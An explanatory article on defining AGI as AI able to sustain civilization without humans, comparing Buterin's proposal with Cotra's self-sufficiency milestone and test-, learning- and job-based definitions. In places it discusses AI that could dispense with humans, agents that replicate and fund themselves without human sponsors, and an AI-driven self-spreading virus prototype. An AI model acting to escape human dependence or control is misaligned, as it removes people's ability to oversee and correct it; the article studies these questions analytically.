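# Defining artificial general intelligence as AI that could sustain civilization without humans

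## What does it mean to define AGI as AI that could sustain civilization without humans?

Under the self-sufficiency definition, an AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, given robot bodies to work with, it could keep civilization going after all humans suddenly disappeared. Even an AI that writes and calculates well would not qualify if the power would fail within weeks because nothing was left that could run the grid. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed this definition in December 2024 in a post on the social network X.

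AGI ordinarily means AI with broad ability comparable to a human's. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a typical definition: a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all intellectual tasks. Both terms compare a machine with people task by task, regardless of who keeps the machine running.

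Buterin's thought experiment removes all humans at once, and with them all the help they give AI, including help that is easy to overlook. A chatbot that drafts a contract seems to work alone, but a person chose the task and will check the result, and thousands of others built the data centre, run the power stations and replace the chips that burn out. The thought experiment gives the AI robot bodies so that it does not fail merely for lack of hands, which leaves open whether it would know what to do with them. With nobody left to assign jobs, the AI would have to notice for itself that an electrical transformer was wearing out, and care enough about the consequences to fix it.

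### Mines, factories and armies

AGI has been linked to running an industrial economy since the term was first used. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He feared that molecular manufacturing, in which microscopic machines would build products and copies of themselves, could let a country multiply its arsenal within days and so tempt its rivals to strike first. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger even if the nanotechnology never worked.

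Gubrud's definition covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organizing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He did not require consciousness or any other competence irrelevant to this work.

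Gubrud emphasized industry because he thought people, more than materials or technology, limited the scale of production and military operations. People tire and go home, make mistakes, and resist being herded into senseless wars. An artificial replacement for the human brain would remove that limit. It would not need twenty years of schooling, because the software could be copied onto as many machines as factories could produce. In an argument close to Buterin's, he also observed that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating, since machines that do all the work of production also produce more machines. He expected ordinary bulk manufacturing to copy itself too, though far more slowly than nanotechnology, for which he imagined a replication time of perhaps fifteen minutes.

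Gubrud's idea still differs from Buterin's in that humans remain and give the orders. The automated war machine he worried about is one that somebody can order into action "without delay or resistance". His AGI can replace a person in any given phase of the work, which does not quite establish that the whole process would work with no people in any phase. Buterin's thought experiment removes the commanders as well as the miners. It is also broader, since a civilization includes more than its industry and its army. Buterin's post does not refer to Gubrud, and the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

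### How the term lost its factories

The term "AGI" came into general use by a different route. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread it, described this on his blog in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to the alternatives. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

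One of those alternatives was "strong AI", the term preferred by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel objected that it implied all other AI was weak, which seemed an odd way to describe the chess computer Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used the term for a thesis they associated with John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. An advantage of "general intelligence" was that it echoed the *g* factor, the general mental ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

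That echo moved the term from industry to psychology. Goertzel and Pennachin's own definition describes a program that solves many kinds of problem in many domains and controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries and dispositions. Such a program has an independent mind, but it could fit the definition and still stop running when the utility company's staff stopped coming to work.

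In those years, the term AGI was used to draw a contrast with the systems most AI researchers were building, so it did not need a precise definition. Those systems, now known as narrow AI, each had a single job, such as reading postal codes, filtering spam or spotting credit card fraud. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the new term was an attempt to get back to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and is now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on games.

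### Inside the cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI no longer works as a loosely defined term. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. For about twenty years, while AGI was still far off, it made little difference which of those ideas a speaker had in mind. Today's AI systems have passed some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of other people's.

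Toner's argument depends on AI abilities being jagged, meaning far above human level at some things and far below it at others. A system can therefore satisfy one definition of AGI years before another. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, or from a preschooler to someone with a doctorate, a system would have satisfied all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the choice among them would have mattered little. Among the definitions Toner lists, François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, looks for a system that efficiently learns new skills outside its training data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A model could do a great deal of office work at a professional standard and satisfy neither definition.

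Toner counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people still put it a decade or more away. The claims near the end of 2025 followed updates to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, according to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026). Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, reports that four academics argued in *Nature* early in 2026 that human-level machine intelligence had arrived by any reasonable criteria. It is hard to see what observation would settle such a dispute, since the two sides may agree about everything the systems can do.

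Toner illustrates the confusion by imagining three people who all say "AGI" and believe they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilization without humans. The third means a machine that works just like a human brain, including being conscious. By 2026, Buterin's idea was familiar enough to be one of her three examples, though Toner doesn't indicate how many people hold it.

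Toner recommends that people stop using the term "AGI", which she sees as having two main uses. Some people use it to predict that things will be very different after a certain point, and she would have them name that point and explain what changes there. She offers several such milestones: self-sufficient AI, fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, and AI that deserves moral consideration. Self-sufficiency matters because an AI that no longer needed humans for energy, chips or anything else could dispense with them. Other people use "AGI" only to mean that AI can still become much more capable. For them she recommends "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but is far enough beyond present systems to indicate a direction.

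The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of treating AGI as a milestone at all, however it is defined. They call the idea "seductive but misguided" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025) and argue that AI's effects will depend on its slow spread through the economy rather than arrive with a sudden breakthrough. This objection is weaker against a definition based on sustaining civilization than against most others, because machines could carry on alone only if that spread had largely happened. But it applies more strongly to Buterin's version, which assumes the AI is given robot bodies, so an AI could meet the definition before the spread had happened.

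### What Buterin proposed

About a year before Toner's essay, Buterin responded to news of OpenAI's products with a post defining AGI as AI powerful enough that, if all humans suddenly disappeared and it were loaded into a robot body, it could carry on civilization independently. Two cryptocurrency news services, Coinlive and ChainCatcher (in *Vitalik*), reproduced the post in English. Both versions give this definition, but their wording differs, apparently because the post was translated out of English and back, so the exact phrasing is unreliable.

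Both versions use the singular "body", which can't be meant literally, because no single robot or person could run a civilization. The natural reading is many copies of the AI in many bodies. Read this way, Buterin's definition compares a population of machines with the whole human workforce, whereas METR's typical definition compares one machine with one human.

Buterin acknowledged that the definition would be very difficult to measure, but he thought it captured the difference many people feel between the AI they are used to and "AGI". He described the familiar kind as a tool that stops being useful when humans stop giving it instructions and data, and AGI as more like a living thing that provides for itself. He defined superintelligence separately. Even AGI in his sense frightened him because of the obvious risk of losing control of it, and he wanted developers to focus on tools that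 make humans more intelligent. In a blog post of 5 January 2025, quoted by BeInCrypto, he thought AGI was likely three years away and superintelligence about three years after that. If he meant the same thing by AGI in both places, he was expecting machines able to run the world by themselves around the start of 2028.

Buterin's appeal to intuition is the weaker part of his case, because he offered no evidence about what people mean by "AGI". The definitions that Toner collected from companies and researchers are nearly all about cognitive tasks, learning or paid work, and none mentions survival without humans. His definition may well describe people's fears about AGI better than their understanding of the term.

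The definition does, however, handle jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks, in a way that most of its rivals do not. If a definition requires AI to do "most tasks", people can argue over which tasks to count, and brilliance in one field can make up for incompetence in another. Requiring AI to sustain a civilization leaves much less room for either. An AI that proves theorems and designs drugs but cannot keep the water pumps working would fail, because everything else would eventually stop too. Observers who disagree about whether an AI with uneven abilities counts as AGI would get a single result under this definition, determined by the indispensable job the AI does worst.

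The drawbacks are that nobody can run the experiment and that "civilization" is vague, as "general" and "intelligence" were. To address the vagueness, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who studies the risk that AI systems could take over the world, dropped both "AGI" and "civilization" in *Self-sufficient AI*. She considered instead whether AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. She called her milestone similar to Buterin's working definition, except that hers also depends on how widely people have deployed AI in the industries that sustain it.

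## What would count as sustaining civilization, and could it be tested?

In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. If every human died, this population would have to keep copying itself until it approached hard physical limits. Cotra expects reaching those limits to involve colonizing space, but she lets readers who think that impossible set the limit at the number of AIs the Earth can support.

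To stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. With today's technology, they would need robots to maintain power stations, power lines and the buildings that house the chips. Next, they would have to make more copies of themselves. Smaller models and better code could fit extra copies onto existing hardware for a while, but eventually the AIs would need more hardware. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, use lithography machines (which print circuit patterns using light) to make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Continued growth would exhaust one source of energy or raw material after another, so they would need new science to find substitutes. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their factories and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic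 storms, which are caused by the sun and can knock out power grids.

Under Cotra's definition, it is enough for the AI population to copy itself at the same level of ability. She thinks it would also quickly train much more capable successors, but she left that out because she wanted a minimal threshold. The threshold is still very demanding, since an AI population could run its power stations and chip plants for fifty years without human help and still fall short because it couldn't cope when an essential metal became scarce.

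### A power grid that people still repair

Buterin's definition and Cotra's can give different results for the same AI. Suppose that everybody dies at a time when AI systems run the mines, chip plants and data centres through robots, but human crews still climb the pylons and replace failed transformers. The AI could do this work too, since it knows the procedures and a few robots have done the job in trials. But the crews were cheap, and the electricity company had not ordered the robots.

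This AI is AGI under Buterin's definition, because he assumes it has robot bodies and considers only what it could do with them. It is probably not self-sufficient under Cotra's definition, because the grid may fail before the AI can build enough robots to repair it. Cotra uses nearly the same example, but adds that the AIs might find a creative solution.

She calls the dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" because she expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate once AI can handle every part of its own production. She thinks automating would be faster and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to change. Someone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with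 her about the future, and she wants a milestone that brings out such disagreements.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects a longer delay. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he debated Cotra about her milestone and estimated that getting from a working prototype of a fully capable humanoid robot to the 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones that could replace people would take ten to twenty years. If he is right, an AI could meet Buterin's definition a decade or more before it met Cotra's. Cotra's definition is more useful for judging whether AIs would in fact outlive us on a given date, while Buterin's is better for describing what an AI can do, since that doesn't depend on whether companies buy robots.

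The definitions also differ on what has to survive. Even if the robots arrive in time, the AIs might power only the data centres and factories and let the rest of the grid go dark, since nobody would be left who needed lit houses, refrigerated food or hospitals. That would meet Cotra's definition, which covers a population that makes nothing but chips, power stations and copies of itself. It is unclear whether it would meet Buterin's. In ChainCatcher's version of his post, AGI both carries on civilization and is a self-sufficient form of life. These are different requirements, since a colony of bacteria is self-sufficient but isn't a civilization. If civilization includes law, scholarship and music, the definition would depend on the AI's values as well as its abilities, because the AI would have to be motivated to keep them going. A definition that requires only material production avoids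 that difficulty and is much easier to check.

The result would also depend on what the AI has on the first day. Buterin's post does not specify the number of robot bodies, while under Cotra's definition the AI has whatever exists when the humans die. The AI in the example could keep the grid running with a hundred million robots in warehouses, but not with only 200. Similarly, if the electricity companies held five years' supply of transformers, an AI that could install transformers but not make them would look self-sufficient for five years. A strict version of the definition would therefore count only what the AI could sustain after the initial stocks had run out.

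The definitions differ on whether the AI population must grow. A population that kept the same data centres running at the same size for two hundred years would fail Cotra's definition, because it would not be making more copies. Buterin's criterion, carrying on civilization, seems to require only maintenance. This difference is smaller than it looks, because factories that can replace every worn-out chip and robot could also make additional ones. Growth mainly adds the need to find new materials and sources of energy. A reasonable middle version would require the AIs to replace all of their equipment once from raw materials, including the machines that make the machines. This would expose most hidden dependencies on humans.

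### Agents that pay their own way

People also call AI self-sufficient or "sovereign" when it is independent in a much weaker sense. In February 2026 a developer, Sigil Wen, announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*. He presented it as the start of "Web 4.0", an internet whose main users would be AI agents. The agent has to pay for its own computing with money it earns. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that it economises when its funds run low and stops when they run out. Bankless added that no one had yet verified that the system worked at any meaningful scale.

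ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduces part of Buterin's reply of 19 February, which began "Bro, this is wrong." He argued that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. He wrote that for now it produced low-quality output that solved nobody's problems, and that once AI became powerful enough to be truly dangerous, the same approach would maximise the risk of an irreversible outcome hostile to humans. CryptoRank reports that he also objected to the claim that the agent was sovereign, since it ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. His complaint was about trusting large companies, but the agent also depends on human labour, because those companies rely on chip plants and power stations that people run.

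*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious version of the idea, in levels. At the first level, a human sponsor pays the agent's bills. At the next, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs. A more advanced agent survives the loss of any single copy, and one at the top level also revises its methods as conditions change. Qu, Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, in which leading agents in 2025 completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. But they note that running costs are falling fast and that an agent could get by on the profits from one narrow kind of work, so agents that cover their own costs may not be far off.

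Even so, an agent at the top of this scale could be no closer to self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense. Its income comes directly or indirectly from humans, and it spends its money at companies with human staff. If everyone died, it would lose its income and soon have nothing to spend its savings on. Qu and colleagues note that some online platforms already let agents hire people for physical tasks. Such an agent becomes independent of its sponsor by paying other humans for help, which Cotra's AIs would have to do without.

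Software that copies itself is independent in another limited way. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that uses AI models to spread and runs on the processors of the machines it infects. Such a program can multiply without its maker's help, but it does not make any chips. In the example of the human-repaired grid, it would stop running when the power failed.

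### How many people would AI still need?

Full self-sufficiency is one end of a scale. Cotra told Lee that it would come quite late and that weaker milestones would probably matter more for policy. These milestones depend on how many humans it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and on whether those humans need expertise or could follow an AI's directions. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee did not dispute this, but nobody has counted, and the total depends heavily on which workers are included. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Miners need food and mines need roads, so a broad count could include a large part of the world's workforce.

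*GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade. Besides electricians, data centres need pipefitters, welders, and heating and cooling technicians before they can start running.

How much an AI depends on people is a matter of their skills as well as their number. Lee imagined a society in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions exactly. He thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way. An AI that needed a thousand such labourers could replace any of them with almost any healthy adult. If it instead needed a thousand engineers who alone knew how to adjust a particular lithography machine,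 it would depend on people far more.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how far the number of humans could fall. She suggested a civilization with millions of robot bodies and only thousands of humans, who would do odds and ends, like the people who still pick things up and put them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee did not find this plausible. He pointed to work that still needs people, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect cables. These jobs are scattered across the world, so even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there for the other 1%. He did not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions, but he was confident it would be more than thousands.

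Rough arithmetic supports him, at least for an economy arranged like today's. Lee expects automation to take over 95% to 99% of a typical job and to leave the rest to a person for a long time. If AI now depends on 30 million people, that would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of the work. GLOBAÏA, a non-profit that visualises global systems, has mapped 394 sites in the AI supply chain, from the cobalt belt at Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of Congo to Veldhoven, the Dutch town that produces the most advanced lithography machines. Four thousand people would be about ten per site, with nobody left to maintain the roads and power lines between them.

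But the AIs would not have to keep today's arrangement. They could close remote mines, standardise parts, or fly a small number of repairers to breakdowns. They could also accept a smaller AI population. An AI civilization of a few thousand data centres might need hundreds of thousands of people, while keeping a single data centre running until its spare parts ran out might take a few dozen. Any estimate of the number of people needed therefore means little without a stated AI population size and length of time.

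The number of people an AI system needs also depends on whether the count covers an ordinary week or one with a major failure. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model of AI and human populations evolving together. In the model, AIs that share the same software and data centres can all fail at once, then recover partly on their own and partly with human help. Their dependence on people falls as they get better at restoring themselves. A real system of this kind might need almost nobody for years and then a great many people within days, nearly all of whom would be missed by a count of the workers on duty.

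### Testing without the catastrophe

Nobody can run the full experiment, but it is fairly easy to show that an AI would fail it, because one indispensable job that no available machine can do is enough. Cotra says that AIs clearly lack the necessary abilities today. Once the obvious gaps have closed, it will be difficult to tell whether an AI would pass.

One substitute is to remove people from a single sector. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that this would still cut output to zero in every major sector. Combine harvesters have made farms much more productive, but if nobody could do any farm work, the harvesters would sit idle and we would starve. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone first produce anything. She doubts anyone would notice it at the time, because no company would hand its work to AIs that could only just do it. Even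 in AI research, which needs few physical skills, she thinks agents left to themselves would probably come to a halt within weeks, though she isn't sure. To find out, somebody would have to run the experiment on purpose and accept the lost output.

Lee proposed a thought experiment in which every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have but manuals do not record. A company could try a small version with AI on a retired production line. The AI would get the manuals and a set of robots but no access to former staff, and the company would measure how long it took to produce a working chip. Cotra expects future AIs to manage such work either because companies will have trained them on the job or because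 they will learn quickly by trial and error. Withholding any records of the production line itself would show whether the AI could manage by learning alone.

A single-sector test is still too easy. A chip plant with no workers would still receive gases, spare parts and electricity from companies staffed by people, who would notice and fix problems. Problems would also compound if every sector lost its people at once. If each of ten stages in a supply chain spoiled half of what it received, less than a thousandth would come out at the end, even though every stage could pass a test that only required it to produce something.

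Another possible test is to fence off a data centre, a power station and a workshop full of robots, keep people out for a year, and log everything that comes in, including software updates and advice sent over the network. The log would be used to measure how much the site depended on outside help. A site that took in ten lorryloads of spare parts a week would be unmanned but far from self-sufficient. If later trials needed fewer finished parts and more raw materials, that would be progress. However, even a very capable AI would fail a strict version of this test, because no single site can hold the whole chip industry.

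Software experiments can examine whether AIs would organise themselves with nobody in charge. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents had limited resources and had to obtain energy to keep running. Without any economic instructions, they produced things, traded, gave one another temporary support and negotiated over access to opportunities. This is some evidence that groups of AIs can divide up work and share scarce supplies on their own, but it has little bearing on whether robots could do physical work such as splicing a high-voltage cable in the rain.

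Cotra would rather watch the real economy than run a trial. She wants someone to map the whole AI production stack, meaning everything it takes to make and run AI, and to record what people and machines do at each step. Researchers could then track from year to year how many humans could die without the AIs being affected. This is probably the most practical of the substitutes, and GLOBAÏA's map of sites is a small start on it. But the count would become hard to interpret as AI neared self-sufficiency. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, humans do a few tasks here and there, and nobody is sure how replaceable those humans are. The last human jobs may well be the hardest to automate, so a fall from ten million workers to ten thousand would not show that the remaining ten thousand would soon be unnecessary.

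A trial of a year or a decade could not establish that AIs would last indefinitely. The power grid, for example, might run perfectly until the first severe geomagnetic storm and then fail. While humans are still alive, anyone deciding whether AI has met the definition will have to judge from partial evidence.

### Is it a fair standard?

One objection is that no individual human could pass the test. An engineer left alone on Earth could not keep a national power grid running, let alone make a computer chip, yet nobody concludes that engineers lack general intelligence.

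Sustaining civilization is a collective standard, which humans meet only in very large numbers. The novelist Charlie Stross, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), estimated that the minimum population for maintaining our technological civilization is between 100 million and one billion. He thought that civil aviation alone might require half a million specialists. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (2025), the economist John Quiggin reached a similar upper bound from history. He notes that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the late twentieth century, apart from some raw materials, and that their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. The fair comparison is therefore with a similarly large population of AIs, each of which might be as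 specialised as an electrician.

These figures are a poor guide to how many AIs would be needed. Stross's estimate allows for constant training, since a speciality with only 500 practitioners would still have to train about twenty new ones a year. AIs could copy the skill instead. In *The Tasmania Effect*, Farrell (2010) connected Stross's question with the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory that small, isolated populations lose complex skills because people learn imperfectly from one another. Farrell cautioned that the theory seemed to rest more on modelling than on direct evidence. Exact copying would protect AIs from that kind of loss, so they might need far fewer experts than humans do, although repairing the pylons would still take as much physical labour.

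A different objection is that the definition confuses intelligence with having a body. A paralysed engineer who can talk a crew through a difficult repair is no less intelligent than the crew. Third Way, an American think tank, notes that some people do consider skill in the physical world a prerequisite for AGI. Buterin's robot bodies partly answer the objection, but much depends on how capable they are. A failure with robots as dexterous and durable as people would be due to the AI, whereas a failure with the robots now on sale might be due to the hardware. Cotra suspects that inadequate "brains" are the main reason humanoid robots are not yet very useful, while Lee places more emphasis on their clumsy hands and how soon they need repair.

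Lee's society of people with earpieces could separate the two. If an AI could run the whole economy by directing people who contributed no expertise, it would have all the necessary knowledge and judgement and would lack only the robots. That version is better for anyone who wants the definition to measure intelligence alone. The objection doesn't apply to Cotra's version, because she says her milestone is not just a matter of capabilities. She wants to know whether AIs would survive without us, and they would need robots to do that.

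## How does it compare with definitions based on tests and on jobs?

Researchers cannot remove all humans to test whether an AI could sustain civilization, but they can already score AI systems against most rival definitions of AGI, and the results differ between definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked a strong version of the claim that AGI has arrived against five kinds of definition. In this version, current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only for definitions based on task performance. It failed for those based on psychological testing, learning and levels of capability. The check gave no result for economic definitions, because there was too little evidence of AI replacing human labour.

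One person did all the scoring, so some of these verdicts may be wrong, but the definitions do measure different things.

### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition based on tests. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Almost all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now draw on this theory.

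Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

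GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Typical tasks, which most people find easy, include naming someone the AI met yesterday and laying out a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week. In August 2026, the project's website still listed no scores for newer models.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs and sensors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with a fuller list of sixteen broad human abilities. The six missing from their list include touch, the sense of movement, and physical coordination, all of which matter to someone repairing a power line.

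An AI could satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. One that scored 100% might not know how to run a chip plant, since few well-educated adults do. A population of AIs could run every mine and power station on Earth and still score only 99% because it lacked musical judgement, which is worth one point.

### What an average hides

A system that cannot form long-term memories but gets full marks in everything else would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, even though each day it would have forgotten the day before. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another, whereas human abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs a way to store what has been learned.

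Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are a system's scores on the ten abilities, each between 0 and 1, the average with exponent p is:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give the weakest scores more influence. At p = 0, M(p) is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati averaged M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

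These figures are less exact than they look. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with one in a million. Using one in a thousand would roughly double GPT-5's geometric mean, from 16% to more than 30%, without any change in the model. The rescoring is therefore more useful as a warning about the 57% score than as a measurement.

A single weakness can lower Fourati's measure much more than it lowers a plain average. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 with a memory score of 30% and no other improvement. On the published scores, the plain average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but Fourati's measure would rise from 24% to about 54%.

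Averaging the scores distorts how far away AGI appears to be, but it doesn't make AGI easier to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for AGI at 100%, and a system with a bad memory can't reach that however good it is at mathematics.

The self-sufficiency definition resembles the extreme case of Fourati's formula, in which the lowest score determines the overall score. Fourati rejected that case as a measure of progress because the overall score stays the same until the weakest ability improves, whatever happens to the other nine. Similarly, an AI that could do every indispensable job except replacing electrical transformers would fail to meet the self-sufficiency definition, as would one that could do none of those jobs.

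### Learning something new

François Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns skills that are new to it, because a developer with enough training data can produce skill at almost any known task. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, follows this approach in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

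The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. To set a human standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the foundation reported that leading AI models scored under 1%.

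In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and automatically condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to this surrounding software. ARC Prize publishes both figures but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

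Whether GPT-6 Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether one counts actions or money. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. But Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human participants received roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

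High scores on these tests also require less computing power than before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, was 91.25% in the foundation's 2026 competition, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs offline on an openly available model and scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 using a single graphics processor for nine hours.

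Frieder's agents work without the kind of memory that GPT-5 lacked. They write confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files that they can consult later. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying ability rather than such workarounds. The difference is unimportant for the self-sufficiency definition, because a power station can supply just as much electricity if the AI running it relies on notes.

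ARC-AGI-3 uses games to test learning by trial and error, which a self-sufficient AI would certainly need. Cotra's AIs might have to rediscover in this way what human engineers knew. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mistakes in a chip plant can also be far more serious than a wasted turn in a game, because they can wreck machines that take months to replace.

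### Five levels

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging", which METR describes as matching unskilled humans in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which means outperforming all skilled humans. The framework rates breadth separately from performance, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

According to Aguilera Briones, the "Competent" level best matches what people had previously meant by AGI. A Competent system would do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. The original framework placed models such as ChatGPT at "Emerging", because they fell below that median in most fields.

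That rating is out of date for the models of late 2026, which have helped solve famous problems in mathematics. It is harder to say whether they are now competent at most non-physical work, because the framework does not specify a list of tasks. Its levels let people agree that a system has improved without agreeing that it is AGI. But a system can reach every level below the top while still being very bad at a few tasks, and a civilization might depend on one of them.

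### Most economically valuable work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is closer to Buterin's than a psychological test is, because work keeps a civilization going. METR uses a related definition in its briefing: AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects lasting months.

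Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the definition favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and she doubts that economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

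Wages are also a poor guide to which jobs AI would have to do to manage alone. Suppose AI outperformed people at work that earns 95% of all wages, but the other 5% included repairing power lines and water pumps, which it couldn't do. It would easily meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, yet it would lose its electricity if everyone died.

METR mentions other economic definitions based on results such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy, rather than on the work AI can do. These results are easier to check, but they are even weaker evidence of self-sufficiency, since a highly profitable product can still depend on people at thousands of companies to keep it running.

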